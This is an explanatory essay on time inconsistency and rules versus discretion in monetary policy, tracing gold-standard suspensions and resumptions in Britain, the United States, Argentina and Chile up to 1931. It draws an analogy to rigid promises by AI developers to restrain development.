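# Hard currency pegs and rigid AI commitments: when binding rules gain credibility and when they break violently

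## Why governments bind themselves, and what a hard peg is

A hard peg is a fixed exchange rate that a government anchors in law or institutions so that changing it would do serious harm. Governments have pegged their money to gold, the US dollar and the euro, and some have given up a national currency altogether. They do this to gain credibility, because people who save, lend or sign wage contracts in a currency have more reason to trust its value when they can see that the government would suffer by changing it. If the government changes the rate anyway, the damage is greater than if it had broken a weaker promise. Somebody has to bear the harm that was meant to deter the change, and households, banks and firms have arranged their affairs on the assumption that the rate would hold. Some hard pegs have lasted for decades, while others have collapsed with great damage.

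Promises to restrain artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty. AI companies have promised to pause development under stated conditions, and researchers have proposed international agreements with automatic penalties. A rigid AI commitment is a promise to limit AI development or deployment that leaves its maker little or no room to depart from it. Such a promise is easy to make while the limit is far off, but hard to keep when the limit is supposed to bind, with competitors close and a great deal of money at stake. Rivals and legislators who foresee this will discount the promise, and those who don't may rely on a restraint that disappears when they need it. Monetary economists have studied this problem for about half a century and can test their ideas against a long record of kept and broken promises.

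### Time inconsistency

The modern argument for binding rules starts from the finding that a government often does not get the best results by choosing the best policy available at each moment. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this is true even if the government means well, understands the effects of its policies and pursues a goal everyone shares.

Their clearest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. Once houses stand there, though, the sensible course is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. Anyone thinking of building can work this out, so announcing that the state will provide no protection deters nobody. The houses go up, and the army's engineers build the levees. If people had believed the announcement, they would have stayed away, and the government would have had no houses to leave unprotected.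 A law against building on the plain gets the better result because it removes the later choice.

Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is best for its maker when announced but stops being best once others have acted on it. Kydland and Wynne (2002), in *Alternative Monetary Constitutions and the Quest for Price Stability*, give a formal test. A policymaker works out the best policy for every future date, then does so again the next day with no new information. If the two plans differ, the first was time inconsistent. They can differ because the first plan must account for how the next day's policy affects what people do today, and by the next day people have already acted.

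Kydland and Prescott point out that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can fall into the trap, because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how tomorrow's policy affects the decisions people make today. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but if inventors expect that, they will invent less. Governments long ago adopted a rule that protects inventions for a fixed term, and hardly anyone proposes deciding the matter afresh after each invention.

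A rule here is a policy fixed in advance that the policymaker must follow. Discretion means choosing the best policy afresh each time, whatever the policymaker announced before. A rule can still respond to events in a way that everyone knows beforehand. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) contrasts a flat ban on flood relief with a rule of this kind, which caps relief at 10 percent of a property's value before the flood. The paper also acknowledges a case for discretion, because if a river that seldom floods sweeps away homes, a flat ban denies relief to people who had no reason to expect trouble.

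Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, gives two conditions for the problem to arise. People's present decisions must depend on what they expect the government to do later, and those decisions must affect others in ways that the people making them ignore. Disaster relief, default on government debt, taxes on capital and monetary policy all meet these conditions.

### Inflation under discretion

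Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what prices will do. If inflation is higher than they expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, and firms hire more. A policymaker who thinks employment is too low, for instance because taxes and unemployment benefits hold it down, therefore has a reason to create surprise inflation. Kydland and Prescott sketched this case, and Barro and Gordon developed it into a theory of why inflation was persistently high in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981; final version 1983). In their model, the public understands the policymaker's incentives and cannot be fooled regularly. Expected inflation rises until the policymaker no longer benefits from creating a further surprise. Unemployment ends up where it would have been anyway, but inflation is higher.

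The version in Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, suits exchange rates best. It describes a small open economy that faces constant foreign prices, so that inflation and the fall in the currency's value are the same thing and a fixed exchange rate means zero inflation. Each period the policymaker wants to keep the following loss as small as possible:

loss = α(k + u + πᵉ − π)² + θπ²

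Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages. The built-in shortfall of employment is k. The shock u, which averages zero, pushes employment up or down, and the policymaker sees it only after wages are set. The weights α and θ measure the dislike of missing the employment target and the dislike of inflation. Write λ for α/(α + θ), a number between 0 and 1 that captures how ready the policymaker is to accept inflation for the sake of jobs. Taking expectations as given, the best choice under discretion is

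π = λ(πᵉ + k + u)

The public knows this. Since shocks average out, its forecast must satisfy πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k), which gives

πᵉ = λk/(1 − λ)

This is the inflation bias of discretion, and it produces no lasting gain in employment, because people already allow for the inflation when they set wages. With a mild distortion, k = 0.0075, and λ = 0.5, the policymaker would choose 0.375 percent inflation if people expected none. If they expected 0.375 percent, the policymaker would choose about 0.56 percent, and both would keep rising until they were equal at 0.75 percent per period. With the same distortion and λ = 0.9, they are equal only at 6.75 percent, nine times as high, because the policymaker gives in more readily and people know it.

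A fixed exchange rate removes the bias, but it also prevents the policymaker from responding to any shock u, including one that puts people out of work. In Obstfeld's model, the fixed rate produces a smaller loss than discretion if the variance of the shocks is less than k²/(1 − λ). The stronger the temptation, the larger the shocks can be before discretion becomes the better choice.

Obstfeld measures the harm under each policy by how much larger shocks would have to be to do equal harm under an ideal policymaker whose promises everyone believed. With typical shocks of 1.2 percent and λ = 0.5, they would have to be 32 percent larger to match discretion and 41 percent larger to match a fixed rate, so discretion is slightly better. With λ = 0.9, the figures are about 490 percent and 216 percent, so the fixed rate is much better, though still far from the ideal. Real policymakers probably lie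 between these cases. Obstfeld finds that even a dedicated inflation fighter, willing to accept three years of unemployment two points above normal to cut inflation permanently from 1 percent to zero, may have a λ of about 0.74.

The ideal policymaker would offset shocks but never try to offset k, which would keep average inflation at zero. Nobody would believe a promise to do this without some means of commitment. One compromise is a fixed exchange rate with an escape clause, a written or understood provision that lets the policymaker set the rule aside in defined circumstances. However, Obstfeld's main finding is that such clauses can themselves unsettle a peg.

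A government that owes money in its own currency is also tempted to create surprise inflation, which shrinks the real value of its debt. Barro and Gordon (1983) estimated in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that one extra percentage point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of US public debt by about $10 billion. By comparison, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, brought in about $8 billion that year by creating money. For a heavily indebted government, reducing its debt may be a stronger motive than creating jobs.

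### Reputation in place of a rule

A government that faces the same choice year after year may not need a binding rule, because it has a reputation to protect. In Barro and Gordon's reputation model, the policymaker announces an inflation rate and decides each period whether to deliver it. People believe the announcement as long as inflation matches their expectations. After a breach, they expect the discretionary rate for one period before trusting the policymaker again. The policymaker therefore compares the gain from surprise inflation now with the loss from distrust in the next period.

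Zero inflation fails this test. In the model, the gain from cheating on a promise of zero is exactly as large as the loss that follows, and the loss comes later, so any discounting of the future tips the balance towards cheating. A promise of modest inflation can survive, because the gain from cheating on it is smaller and most of the loss remains. Let D be the inflation rate under discretion, and let q be the weight the policymaker puts today on a loss one period ahead. The lowest rate the policymaker can credibly promise is then

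D × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

At q = 0.9 this is about 5 percent of D, close to what a perfect rule would deliver. At q = 0.5 it is a third of D. Reputation works for patient governments but fails when immediate needs outweigh the future, as in war. It also fails if everyone knows when the last period will be, because by then the policymaker has no reputation left to protect.

Barro and Gordon could not settle how long distrust should last after a breach. Different answers each give a consistent outcome. This is an example of multiple equilibria, in which different expectations can each be self-fulfilling, so the same policy can end well or badly. In a version of the model where conditions vary, the policymaker does best to keep inflation painfully low in quiet times to build up credibility for an emergency.

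Economists disagree about whether governments need binding rules at all. Kydland and Wynne report that Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objects that central banks ended the high inflation of the 1970s through determined use of discretion, without any new rule to bind them. Central bankers whom Blinder surveyed mostly thought that credibility comes from a good track record. In support of the case for rules, Peter Ireland tested the long-run link between unemployment and inflation that Barro and Gordon's theory implies and could not reject it in US data. The normal level of unemployment rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and so did inflation. But this support is weakened because other economists explain the same pattern differently. They argue that policymakers first believed inflation could create lasting jobs and then learned that it could not.

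Blinder's point is strongest when a central bank has a record to build on and time to build it. A government with a history of inflation and a short hold on office has neither. Stokey adds that rules are also useful because foolish, greedy or short-sighted people sometimes govern, a reason that has little to do with time inconsistency. In a model where farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random, a simple rule becomes worthwhile once short-sighted governments are likely enough, because it restrains them a good deal and does little harm under a farsighted one.

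Stokey also explains why a government that wants to be trusted might promise a fixed exchange rate. Anyone can look up the exchange rate, so a broken promise is visible at once. If the central bank promises a rate of money growth, the public has to infer its conduct from inflation, which also moves for other reasons, so the public will sometimes punish a bank that kept its promise. A central bank that cannot commit may therefore prefer a peg even where a money-growth target would control inflation somewhat more accurately.

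### From floating rates to another country's money

Under a commodity standard, a government fixes the value of its money in terms of a good such as gold or silver. Under the gold standard, the best known of these, the central bank stood ready to buy and sell gold without limit at an announced price. Convertibility is the right to exchange money for gold or a foreign currency at a fixed price, and the parity is the official fixed price. A suspension ends convertibility temporarily, with the stated intention of restoring it, while a devaluation permanently lowers the parity. Kydland and Wynne credit the gold standard with stable prices over long periods, because price rises, which often came with wars, tended to reverse afterwards. A drawback was that prices had to fall if the economy grew and the central bank's gold did not.

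Modern arrangements differ mainly in exit cost, meaning what a party loses by abandoning its commitment, including political, financial and legal losses. In *Choosing an Exchange Rate Regime* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel ranks nine of them from most to least flexible, starting with a free float and ending with currency boards, dollarization (the adoption of another country's currency, usually the dollar) and monetary union. The five below are enough to follow most monetary history. The counts come from the appendices to the International Monetary Fund's annual report (2025). The IMF classifies countries and territories by what they do, which may differ from what they announce.

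| Arrangement | What the government promises | What leaving takes | Number, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating | No particular rate | Nothing, as there is no promise to break | 61 |
| Crawling peg | A rate that moves in small steps | Announcing a different path | 3 |
| Adjustable peg | A parity it may change under pressure | Announcing a new parity | 41 |
| Currency board | A parity, convertibility on demand and reserves behind the money | Usually changing a law, and unsettling contracts that rely on the parity | 12 |
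| Another country's currency | No money of its own | Creating a currency and persuading people to hold it | 15 |

The figure for adjustable pegs is the IMF's count of "conventional pegs", its closest category. Another 63 members and territories manage their exchange rates in less definite ways. The floating group includes the 20 countries that used the euro at the time, because the euro floats, although each has given up its national currency and would find it very hard to leave the euro.

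A currency board issues domestic money only against foreign reserves and exchanges it on demand at a fixed rate. *Currency Boards in Retrospect and Prospect* (Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2008) includes a high cost of exit in the definition. The money supply adjusts almost automatically. It shrinks when people exchange domestic money for dollars, because the board takes that money out of circulation, and it grows when dollars flow in. The board cannot print money to finance a budget deficit, which is much of its appeal, but it also cannot print money to rescue a bank during a run.

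By the end of the 1990s, many economists had come to think that only hard pegs and floating rates were safe. Fischer (2001), in *Exchange Rate Regimes*, found that among 22 developed and 33 emerging economies, the share with arrangements in between fell markedly from 1991 to 1999, while the shares with hard pegs and floating rates both rose. The version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2001) argues more narrowly that soft pegs are prone to crisis and do not last in countries open to international capital flows, but that many kinds of flexible rate remain workable there.

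Argentina's currency board collapsed within a year. In *The Continuing Bipolar Conundrum*, Bubula and Otker-Robe (2004) define hard pegs by the strict institutional commitments behind them. They took the collapse as evidence that markets can also attack the arrangements at either end of the range from hard pegs to free floats. Currency boards had been common in colonial times and had returned to favour in the 1990s, especially in central and eastern Europe, but they then fell out of favour again.

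## Gold payments suspended and restored: Britain 1797–1821 and the United States 1862–1879

A government that cannot print money has trouble paying for a war. During major wars, the leading gold-standard countries therefore suspended their promise to exchange notes for gold, printed and borrowed what they needed, and went back to paying gold at the old price some years after the peace. Britain did this between 1797 and 1821, and the United States between 1862 and 1879.

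Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that such suspensions were part of the rule. They call the gold standard a contingent rule, one with an escape clause. A government could stop paying gold in an emergency that everyone recognised, on the understanding that it would resume at the original parity afterwards. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, compared this idea with the record of 21 countries. Specie is gold or silver money, and before about 1880 many countries tied their currencies to silver or to both metals.

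In Bordo and Kydland's simple version of the rule, a country at war from date h to date e is off gold from h until e + d, where d is an adjustment period of the same length after every war, and on gold at all other times. Suspending gold payments at h therefore follows the rule. The government is exercising discretion if it postpones payments again at e + d or resumes them at a lower parity.

The clause was useful because of the way governments pay for wars. If taxes had to cover the whole cost at once, rates would rise so far that people worked and invested less just when the country most needed them to. It is better to borrow and spread the taxes over many years. But lenders allow for the government's temptation to inflate its debt away, and pay less for its bonds. For a bond that promises a fixed sum in one year, the price per pound promised is

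q = (1 − δ)/(1 + r)

where r is the interest rate and δ is the share that lenders expect to lose through inflation or default. At 5 percent interest, lenders who expect no loss will pay about £95 for a promise of £100. If they expect to lose 30 percent, they will pay about £67. A government that can make people believe in its return to gold can therefore use the printing press during the war and still borrow on fair terms.

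### The paper pound

Britain had kept a fixed gold price since 1717 when it went to war with revolutionary France in 1793. Gold soon began to leave the country because France was returning to metal coin after its revolutionary paper money collapsed, and Britain was paying subsidies to its allies. The Bank of England was then a private company that issued notes and managed the government's debt. Its gold reserve fell from £8 million in 1791 to little more than £1 million in 1797, according to O'Brien and Palma (2018) in *Danger to the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street?*. In February 1797 French troops landed in Wales. The news reached London on the 25th, the king's Privy Council met the next day, and the Bank stopped paying gold on Monday the 27th.

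The government's order recommended that payment resume by 24 June. *The Rise of the Gold Standard, 1660-1819* reprints a newspaper account of a meeting that Monday morning at which about 60 bankers agreed to support the Bank's notes. Hundreds of merchants publicly promised to accept the notes, and the government kept taking them for taxes. By late 1799 the Bank had £8 million in reserve again. But the war continued, and Parliament kept extending the suspension. In December 1803 it set payment to resume six months after a definitive peace treaty.

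Britain printed little money to pay for the war. According to Bordo and Kydland, taxes covered 58 percent of wartime spending from 1793 to 1815, bonds 40.5 percent and new money only 1.5 percent. In 1815 prices were about 22 percent higher than in 1797, and the public debt had risen to more than twice the country's yearly income.

The gold premium, the percentage by which the market price of gold exceeded the mint's official price, followed the course of the war. It was small until 1808, rose as Napoleon's armies overran Spain, and peaked at about 45 percent in mid-1813, when a paper pound bought only 69 percent as much gold as it would have at the official price. It fell to 16 percent with the peace treaty of June 1814, then jumped to 38 percent in March 1815, when Napoleon returned to Paris and before Britain had spent anything on fighting him again. By September, after Waterloo, it had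 fallen to 14 percent.

A parliamentary committee had meanwhile blamed the pound's fall on the Bank's notes. Its Bullion Report of 1810 recommended resuming gold payments within two years, even if the war went on. The government refused and denied that the pound had depreciated. It did not openly plead that it needed the money, for fear of weakening confidence in the paper pound. Bordo and Kydland find that over the next ten years there was little discussion of resuming at a lower parity or not resuming at all.

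Britain did not resume gold payments on schedule after the war. Parliament chose dates in 1816 and 1818, but each time the Bank asked for a postponement, saying that exchange rates were unfavourable. It feared that foreigners would take their capital home in gold. It had also lent so much to the government that it could not easily reduce its note issue until the government repaid some of the debt. Peel's Act of July 1819 dealt with both difficulties. The Bank would begin paying in gold bars in February 1820, at a price that fell in steps to the old parity, and would pay in full by May 1823. The government would repay £10 million of its short-term debt to the Bank.

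Prices had been falling since early 1816, amid a post-war depression. The deflation hurt farming interests and Birmingham manufacturers, who called for a lower parity. They failed, and the Bank resumed full payment on 1 May 1821, two years before the deadline.

### The greenbacks

When the American Civil War began in 1861, the federal government planned to pay for it with taxes and loans. Within a year it was also printing notes, which became known as greenbacks. The Legal Tender Acts, which authorised the notes, presumed that holders could eventually exchange them for gold but set no date or method. Taxes paid for 21 percent of wartime spending, bonds for 61 percent and new money for 18 percent, twelve times the British share.

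Congress moved quickly towards gold after the Civil War. The Contraction Act of April 1866 provided for a gradual withdrawal of greenbacks, but prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the act in February 1868. For the next seven years "hard-money" politicians, who wanted an early return to gold, fought "soft-money" politicians, who opposed it for different reasons. Some rejected the gold standard altogether, and some wanted a lower parity. Others accepted a return to gold but wanted to wait until the economy had grown enough to need all the notes in circulation.

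The advantage shifted repeatedly between supporters and opponents of a return to gold. In March 1869 the Public Credit Act guaranteed that the government would repay its bonds in gold. The Supreme Court struck down the Legal Tender Acts in February 1870 and reversed itself in May 1871. In 1873 the Treasury reissued $26 million of retired greenbacks. Then an outgoing Republican Congress passed, by a majority of one, the Resumption Act of 1875, which set 1 January 1879 as the date for paying gold. The Treasury began building a gold reserve and retiring greenbacks. The 1876 presidential election could still have upset the plan, since one candidate opposed resumption outright and another, the Democrat Samuel Tilden, leaned towards soft money. The hard-money Republican, Rutherford Hayes, won by one electoral vote. The historian Irwin Unger thought that a Tilden victory would have changed the date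 at most. The Treasury began paying gold on the appointed day, at the pre-war parity of $20.67 an ounce.

Bond prices suggest that investors were calmer about the return to gold than politicians were. Some US bonds paid in gold and others in greenbacks. The greenback bonds had the lower yield even though the greenback was the weaker currency, so investors must have expected it to gain value. Charles Calomiris used the gap in yields to estimate how fast they expected it to rise, and compared that with its actual rise. Bordo and Kydland report that the forecasts were nearly right in most half-years from 1869 to 1878. They were off by about 1.5 percentage points in the first half of 1869, when Congress guaranteed gold to bondholders, and by about as much in the first half of 1876, before that year's election.

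Calomiris's series starts four years after the war. Payne, Szőke and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Financing US Federal Debt Under a Gold Standard*, estimated yields on federal bonds back to 1791 and concluded that even during the fighting investors expected a return to gold, so the government could borrow without paying extra for the risk of repayment in depreciated paper. It still paid extra for the risk of outright default until the end of the century.

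### What made a suspension believable

War was a good trigger for suspension because everyone could see when it began and ended, and few people would suspect a government of fighting one as a pretext for printing money. Bordo and Schwartz add that the rule had to be simple, with only a few exceptions. In theory the best rule would allow for many kinds of bad luck, but each further exception gives a government another excuse to suspend and the public more reason to doubt its justification.

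People also needed to see how the government would return to gold payments. Peel's Act and the Resumption Act each set a date and provided the means, by reducing the note issue or building up gold. The Bank of France went further, limiting its note issue while specie payments were suspended from 1848 to 1850, after a revolution, and from 1870 to 1878, during and after the war with Prussia. The franc stayed close to parity both times.

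Finally, keeping the promise had to benefit the government, which it did by making borrowing cheaper, especially in the next war. France had defaulted on its debts after the American Revolutionary War and then destroyed its paper money through hyperinflation in the 1790s, so it had to fight the Napoleonic Wars mainly on taxes, while Britain could combine taxes, loans and notes. Italy also paid more to borrow while the lira was inconvertible from 1866 to 1883, when its government bonds yielded over 2 percentage points more than French ones, after allowing for exchange-rate changes. The gap nearly vanished when Italy paid gold. Italy suspended again in 1894 and stayed off gold until after the First World War, yet the gap shrank to half a percentage point after 1902, as the government balanced its budget and kept money growth low. Lenders apparently cared about the government's conduct as well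 as its formal promise.

A financial crisis was a weaker excuse than a war for suspending gold payments, because a government or central bank may have caused the crisis by borrowing or printing too much money. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it had, so a suspension during a bank run looked much like an attempt to escape the consequences of bad policy. Bordo and Schwartz think the rule may have allowed a temporary suspension in a crisis as a second exception, provided the authorities had not caused the crisis, but they expect such a suspension to arouse suspicion. A suspension after a fall in export prices would raise the same doubts.

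Britain found a narrower exception for crises. An 1844 act limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold backing. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Treasury allowed the Bank to exceed the limit while it went on paying gold. The Bank needed to use this permission only in 1857, because the announcement was enough to calm people in the other two panics. In the American case, Bordo and Kydland count the bank restrictions of 1837 and 1857 as suspensions of gold payment, whereas Bordo and Schwartz say that convertibility continued. If historians cannot agree whether a country used the clause, people at the time can hardly have been sure what it allowed.

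### Argentina and Chile

Argentina began paying gold in 1867 and stopped in 1876, after several years of political unrest and growing deficits. The exchange rate returned to parity by 1881, but the government could not restore payment until 1883. It stopped again in January 1885, after heavy public spending and during a financial crisis in Europe. Loose budgets continued, and in 1890 the country defaulted on its foreign debt. It resumed gold payments in 1899 after several years of austerity, this time with a form of currency board, a distant forerunner of its 1990s dollar peg. That arrangement lasted until war broke out in 1914.

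Poor harvests and trade deficits drained Chile of metal, and in July 1878, after a bank run, the authorities made bank notes inconvertible. The next year Chile went to war with Bolivia and Peru, and the government paid for the war by printing notes. Chile won and captured provinces that gave it a world monopoly of nitrate, used in fertiliser and explosives, but it still did not restore convertibility. A law of 1887 required the government to burn its own notes until the total fell from 25 million pesos to 18 million, but the total rose. A second law, in 1892, worked until political discontent led the government to print again. Chile returned to gold at a devalued rate in 1895, but three years later a rumour of war with Argentina set off another run and ended payment until 1925, when Chile returned to gold after devaluing again.

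The British and American suspensions each had a single recognisable cause and ended at the old parity. In Argentina and Chile, war, deficits, bank runs and falling export prices all contributed, and people expected less of each new return to convertibility after the last one failed. Bordo and Schwartz found that countries with this kind of record usually changed the parity after a suspension. They are careful about assigning blame, however, because both countries depended on exporting a few commodities whose prices they could not control, and so had more occasions than Britain to break their promises.

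### Twenty-one countries and the London capital market

Bordo and Schwartz divide the countries they study into a core of four (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) and a periphery of 17. The core countries kept the rule without a lapse from 1880 to 1914, as did Australia, Canada, the Scandinavian countries, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Japan kept it after adopting gold in 1897. The countries of southern Europe and Latin America mostly did not.

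Countries that kept the rule had lower and steadier inflation, and their money supplies grew more steadily too. The standard deviation of yearly money growth was 3.8 percentage points in the core countries, compared with 15.9 in Argentina, Brazil and Chile. It is hard to tell cause from effect, because the rule may have disciplined governments, or governments with calm economies may have found it easy to keep.

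Bordo and Schwartz tried to separate these possibilities with a statistical method that splits disturbances into demand shocks, which mostly reflect policy, and supply shocks, which come from outside. Both kinds were smaller in the core, the richer countries that generally kept the rule. But the core's supply shocks were considerably larger under the gold standard than after 1945, so it did not stay on gold merely because it faced no serious shocks. For Latin America and southern Europe the question remains open, since large shocks may have caused the lax policies. The method also assumes that demand shocks have no lasting effect on output, which economists dispute.

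If paying gold worked as a seal of approval, it should have attracted foreign capital. Bordo and Schwartz looked at capital calls, the sums London investors actually paid for newly issued securities.

| Country | Years | Paying gold? | Average capital calls per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1865–66 | No | 6 |
| Argentina | 1867–76 | Yes, until May 1876 | 8 |
| Argentina | 1877–83 | No, until 1883 | 6 |
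| Argentina | 1884 | Yes | 53 |
| Argentina | 1885–99 | No, until 1899 | 32 |
| Argentina | 1900–14 | Yes, until 1914 | 79 |
| United States | 1865–78 | No | 145 |
| United States | 1879–89 | Yes | 59 |
| United States | 1890–96 | Yes, but silver laws put it in doubt | 74 |
| United States | 1897–1914 | Yes | 113 |

The Argentine averages loosely fit the theory. One of them covers a single year, and British investors invested heavily from 1886 to 1889 while the peso was inconvertible, apparently because they cared more about the country's growth than its currency. The American figures contradict the theory, since more capital arrived before resumption than after. Bordo and Schwartz note that the largest increase of the half-century came in the two years after the Resumption Act, so a believable promise may have mattered as much as payment itself. They did not adjust for profits, the business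 cycle or political stability, and they treat the link as only suggestive. They also mention that Chile borrowed in sterling at prevailing rates while its currency was inconvertible, which does not fit well with the idea that lenders punished a country for leaving gold.

### Did people know the rule at the time?

According to Giovannini (1993), in *Bretton Woods and Its Precursors*, the escape-clause account requires that people could easily forecast the return to fixed rates from conditions they knew, and that governments returned because they wanted to restore the rule.

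Britain meets part of this test. By 1803 the law required payment to resume six months after a definitive peace. Britain had also briefly suspended payment before, in 1696 during a great recoinage and in 1745 during the Jacobite rising, but these precedents hadn't prepared people for 24 years of paper money. After Waterloo, Parliament broke its own timetable by postponing resumption. Bordo and Kydland accept that these postponements were discretionary and that each one made people doubt the government's intentions.

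The rule is harder to identify at the start of the American suspension. Congress authorised the greenbacks without saying how or when they would become payable in gold. It promised gold to bondholders in 1869 and to everyone else in 1875, despite opposition that nearly won. Bordo and Kydland concede that much of the period looks like discretion, and they base their case for a rule on the bond market and the eventual return to gold.

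The delay d was never fixed either. Britain took almost six years to resume after Waterloo, France about seven after its war with Prussia, and the United States nearly fourteen after the Civil War. People seem to have agreed on where they expected policy to end up but had little idea when, which is much less than the rule in the model specifies.

Hindsight also affects which countries economists count as having kept their commitment to gold. Some would leave the United States out of the core group because Congress passed laws in 1878 and 1890 that expanded silver money and threatened gold payments. Bordo and Schwartz include it because the threat passed and the country did not suspend gold payments. Investors in 1893 could not know the threat would pass, although one estimate puts the chance of a successful run on the dollar's gold backing that year at only about 6 percent.

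O'Brien and Palma instead think people accepted the notes because the Bank of England had behaved cautiously for a century. Until the 1790s it had not expanded its notes relative to coin any faster in wartime than in peacetime. It had also refused several government requests for money, including one for £2.5 million. On this account, Britain could suspend gold payments safely because it had an institution with its own reputation to protect, and a country could not acquire such an institution by announcing an escape clause.

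They also doubt that the gold premium measured what people expected of future policy. It may have reflected hoarding and the poor state of the coinage, and it had largely vanished soon after Waterloo, long before Parliament set a date for resumption. This objection has some force for the premium's slow movements, but it explains less well why the premium more than doubled when Napoleon returned, since neither the coinage nor the Bank's note issue had changed much. Still, a rise on bad war news could mean that people expected a later return to gold, a lower parity or a shortage of gold, and the premium alone does not show which. The American evidence is stronger because it compares two promises by the same borrower that differed mainly in the money the borrower would pay in.

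### Was the old parity worth it?

Returning to gold at the old par rewarded people who had lent in depreciated money. Someone who bought British bonds in mid-1813 with £100 of paper, then worth about £69 in gold, drew interest on the full £100 in gold from 1821. Taxpayers covered the difference while prices and many incomes were falling. But devaluing in May 1819 would have spared the country little, because the gold premium was already down to about 2 percent. To avoid the deflation, Britain would have had to devalue in 1815 or 1816, and by then it had issued so little extra paper money that returning to par was manageable.

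Britain covered about 68 percent of its spending in the First World War by borrowing and printing money, compared with 42 percent in the wars against France. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the successful return to gold in 1821 may have helped make this possible, though a century of growth in British wealth and finance probably helped as well. The United States had also kept its promise to restore gold payments, but it did not finance a larger share of the First World War by borrowing and printing money than it had of the Civil War. On this evidence, returning to gold was probably worthwhile for Britain, but the benefit to the United States is harder to see, and the return caused more political strife there.

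Bordo and Kydland note that the vote was more restricted in Britain before 1821 than in the United States after 1865, and that this held back the campaign for a lower pound. Members of Parliament had to own property, and many held government debt, which falling prices made more valuable. Most of the farm workers and Birmingham artisans who lived through the deflation could not vote. In the United States, where far more debtors could vote, the supporters of soft money almost won.

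## The gold standard between the wars, 1925–1936

The First World War forced almost every country off gold. Most returned in the 1920s, including Britain in 1925, but Britain left again in September 1931, and the last important holdouts had left by the end of 1936. Britain had given the vote to nearly all men in 1918 and to women on equal terms in 1928, so workers hurt by deflation could now vote against it. Strong trade unions could also resist wage cuts.

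### Why nobody would have trusted a suspension

Before 1914, speculators helped the leading central banks defend their parities. When the pound weakened, speculators bought it because they expected it to recover, and their buying helped it do so. Central banks also lent to one another in emergencies, as in 1890 and 1907.

Bordo and Schwartz, drawing on the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, argue that governments between the wars could not use the old escape clause without setting off capital flight. Domestic politics now influenced the money supply, and central banks cooperated less. Defending a parity required high interest rates, which raised unemployment, and a government facing an election might not keep defending it. If the government suspended gold payments and promised to resume them later, holders of its currency would suspect that it had already chosen jobs over gold.

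Their doubts would then make the suspension dangerous. A holder of the currency who is sure that the old parity will return loses little by waiting, but one who sees an even chance of a 30 percent devaluation expects to lose 15 percent. That is far more than a few months' interest could make up, so the doubtful holder will sell at the first sign of trouble.

By 1931, people had less reason than before 1914 to expect a country that suspended the gold standard to return at its old parity. Lawrence Officer, in an encyclopaedia article on the gold standard, notes that Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands returned at their pre-war parities, while France, Belgium and Italy returned at much lower ones. Germany, Austria and Hungary had to introduce new currencies after hyperinflation. Investors could remember several suspensions that had ended in heavy losses.

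### Britain's return at the old parity

Britain went back to gold in 1925 at the pre-war price, which made the pound worth about $4.87. John Maynard Keynes objected that this was too high. Officer reports that British prices at that rate were about 10 percent above those of Britain's trading partners. Exporters needed lower prices and wages to compete, but unions kept wages up in the export industries. Exports stayed depressed, unemployment in those industries stayed high, and Britain had chronic balance-of-payments problems.

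The Bank of England also had little gold for the role it played. Many central banks held pounds in their reserves on the understanding that they could exchange them for gold. In 1928 sterling made up 77 percent of the world's official holdings of foreign currency, but Britain had only 7 percent of official gold. The Bank's gold and dollars covered about a third of London's short-term debts to foreign governments and central banks.

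That ratio had been about as low in 1913, but Britain's creditors and debtors had changed. Britain now owed much of the money to France and the United States, while many of its claims were on weaker countries such as Germany. France resented sterling's special position and wanted to exchange its pounds for gold.

### How the fixed rate spread deflation

Countries that lost gold had to reduce their money supply or eventually stop exchanging their currency for gold, while countries that gained gold were under no such pressure to expand theirs. *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1991) describes how this imbalance spread falling prices around the world.

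The law required many central banks to hold gold equal to about 40 percent of their notes and deposits. If a bank with 40 million in gold and 100 million in notes and deposits lost 4 million in gold, it would have to cut its notes and deposits to 90 million, a reduction two and a half times the gold loss. In 1929 a group of 41 countries held $9.4 billion in gold, but only $2.2 billion was above the legal minimum.

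Meanwhile, France's share of the gold held by 24 countries rose from 15 percent in 1928 to 32 percent in 1932, and the United States held more than 40 percent throughout. The Bank of France could not easily turn its gold into more money because it was barred from buying government bonds in the market. Such bans generally dated from the efforts to end inflation in the 1920s, but the French one now helped to cause deflation abroad. The Federal Reserve tightened policy in 1928, partly to avoid losing gold to France but mainly to restrain speculation in shares.

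Once prices were falling, a central bank that tried to stop the fall on its own lost gold and had to raise interest rates again. Deflation also weakened banks, which owed depositors fixed sums while their borrowers' incomes and property values fell. A central bank would normally lend freely in a bank run, but one defending its gold often raised interest rates instead. Bernanke and James found virtually no serious banking panics in countries that had left gold, though most had also strengthened their banking systems by then.

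### September 1931

The crisis that drove Britain off gold began in Austria. In May 1931 the Creditanstalt, the country's largest bank, failed after years in which the authorities had merged insolvent banks into healthier ones. The run spread to Germany, which introduced exchange controls in July, restricting the purchase of foreign currency and the movement of money abroad. Rumours then circulated that London merchant banks had lent heavily in Germany and Hungary.

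Investors lost confidence in the pound in mid-July 1931, when Britain also had budgetary and political troubles. The Bank of England lost much of its reserves. It borrowed abroad, but too little, and investors took the loans as a sign of weakness. Britain suspended gold payments in September.

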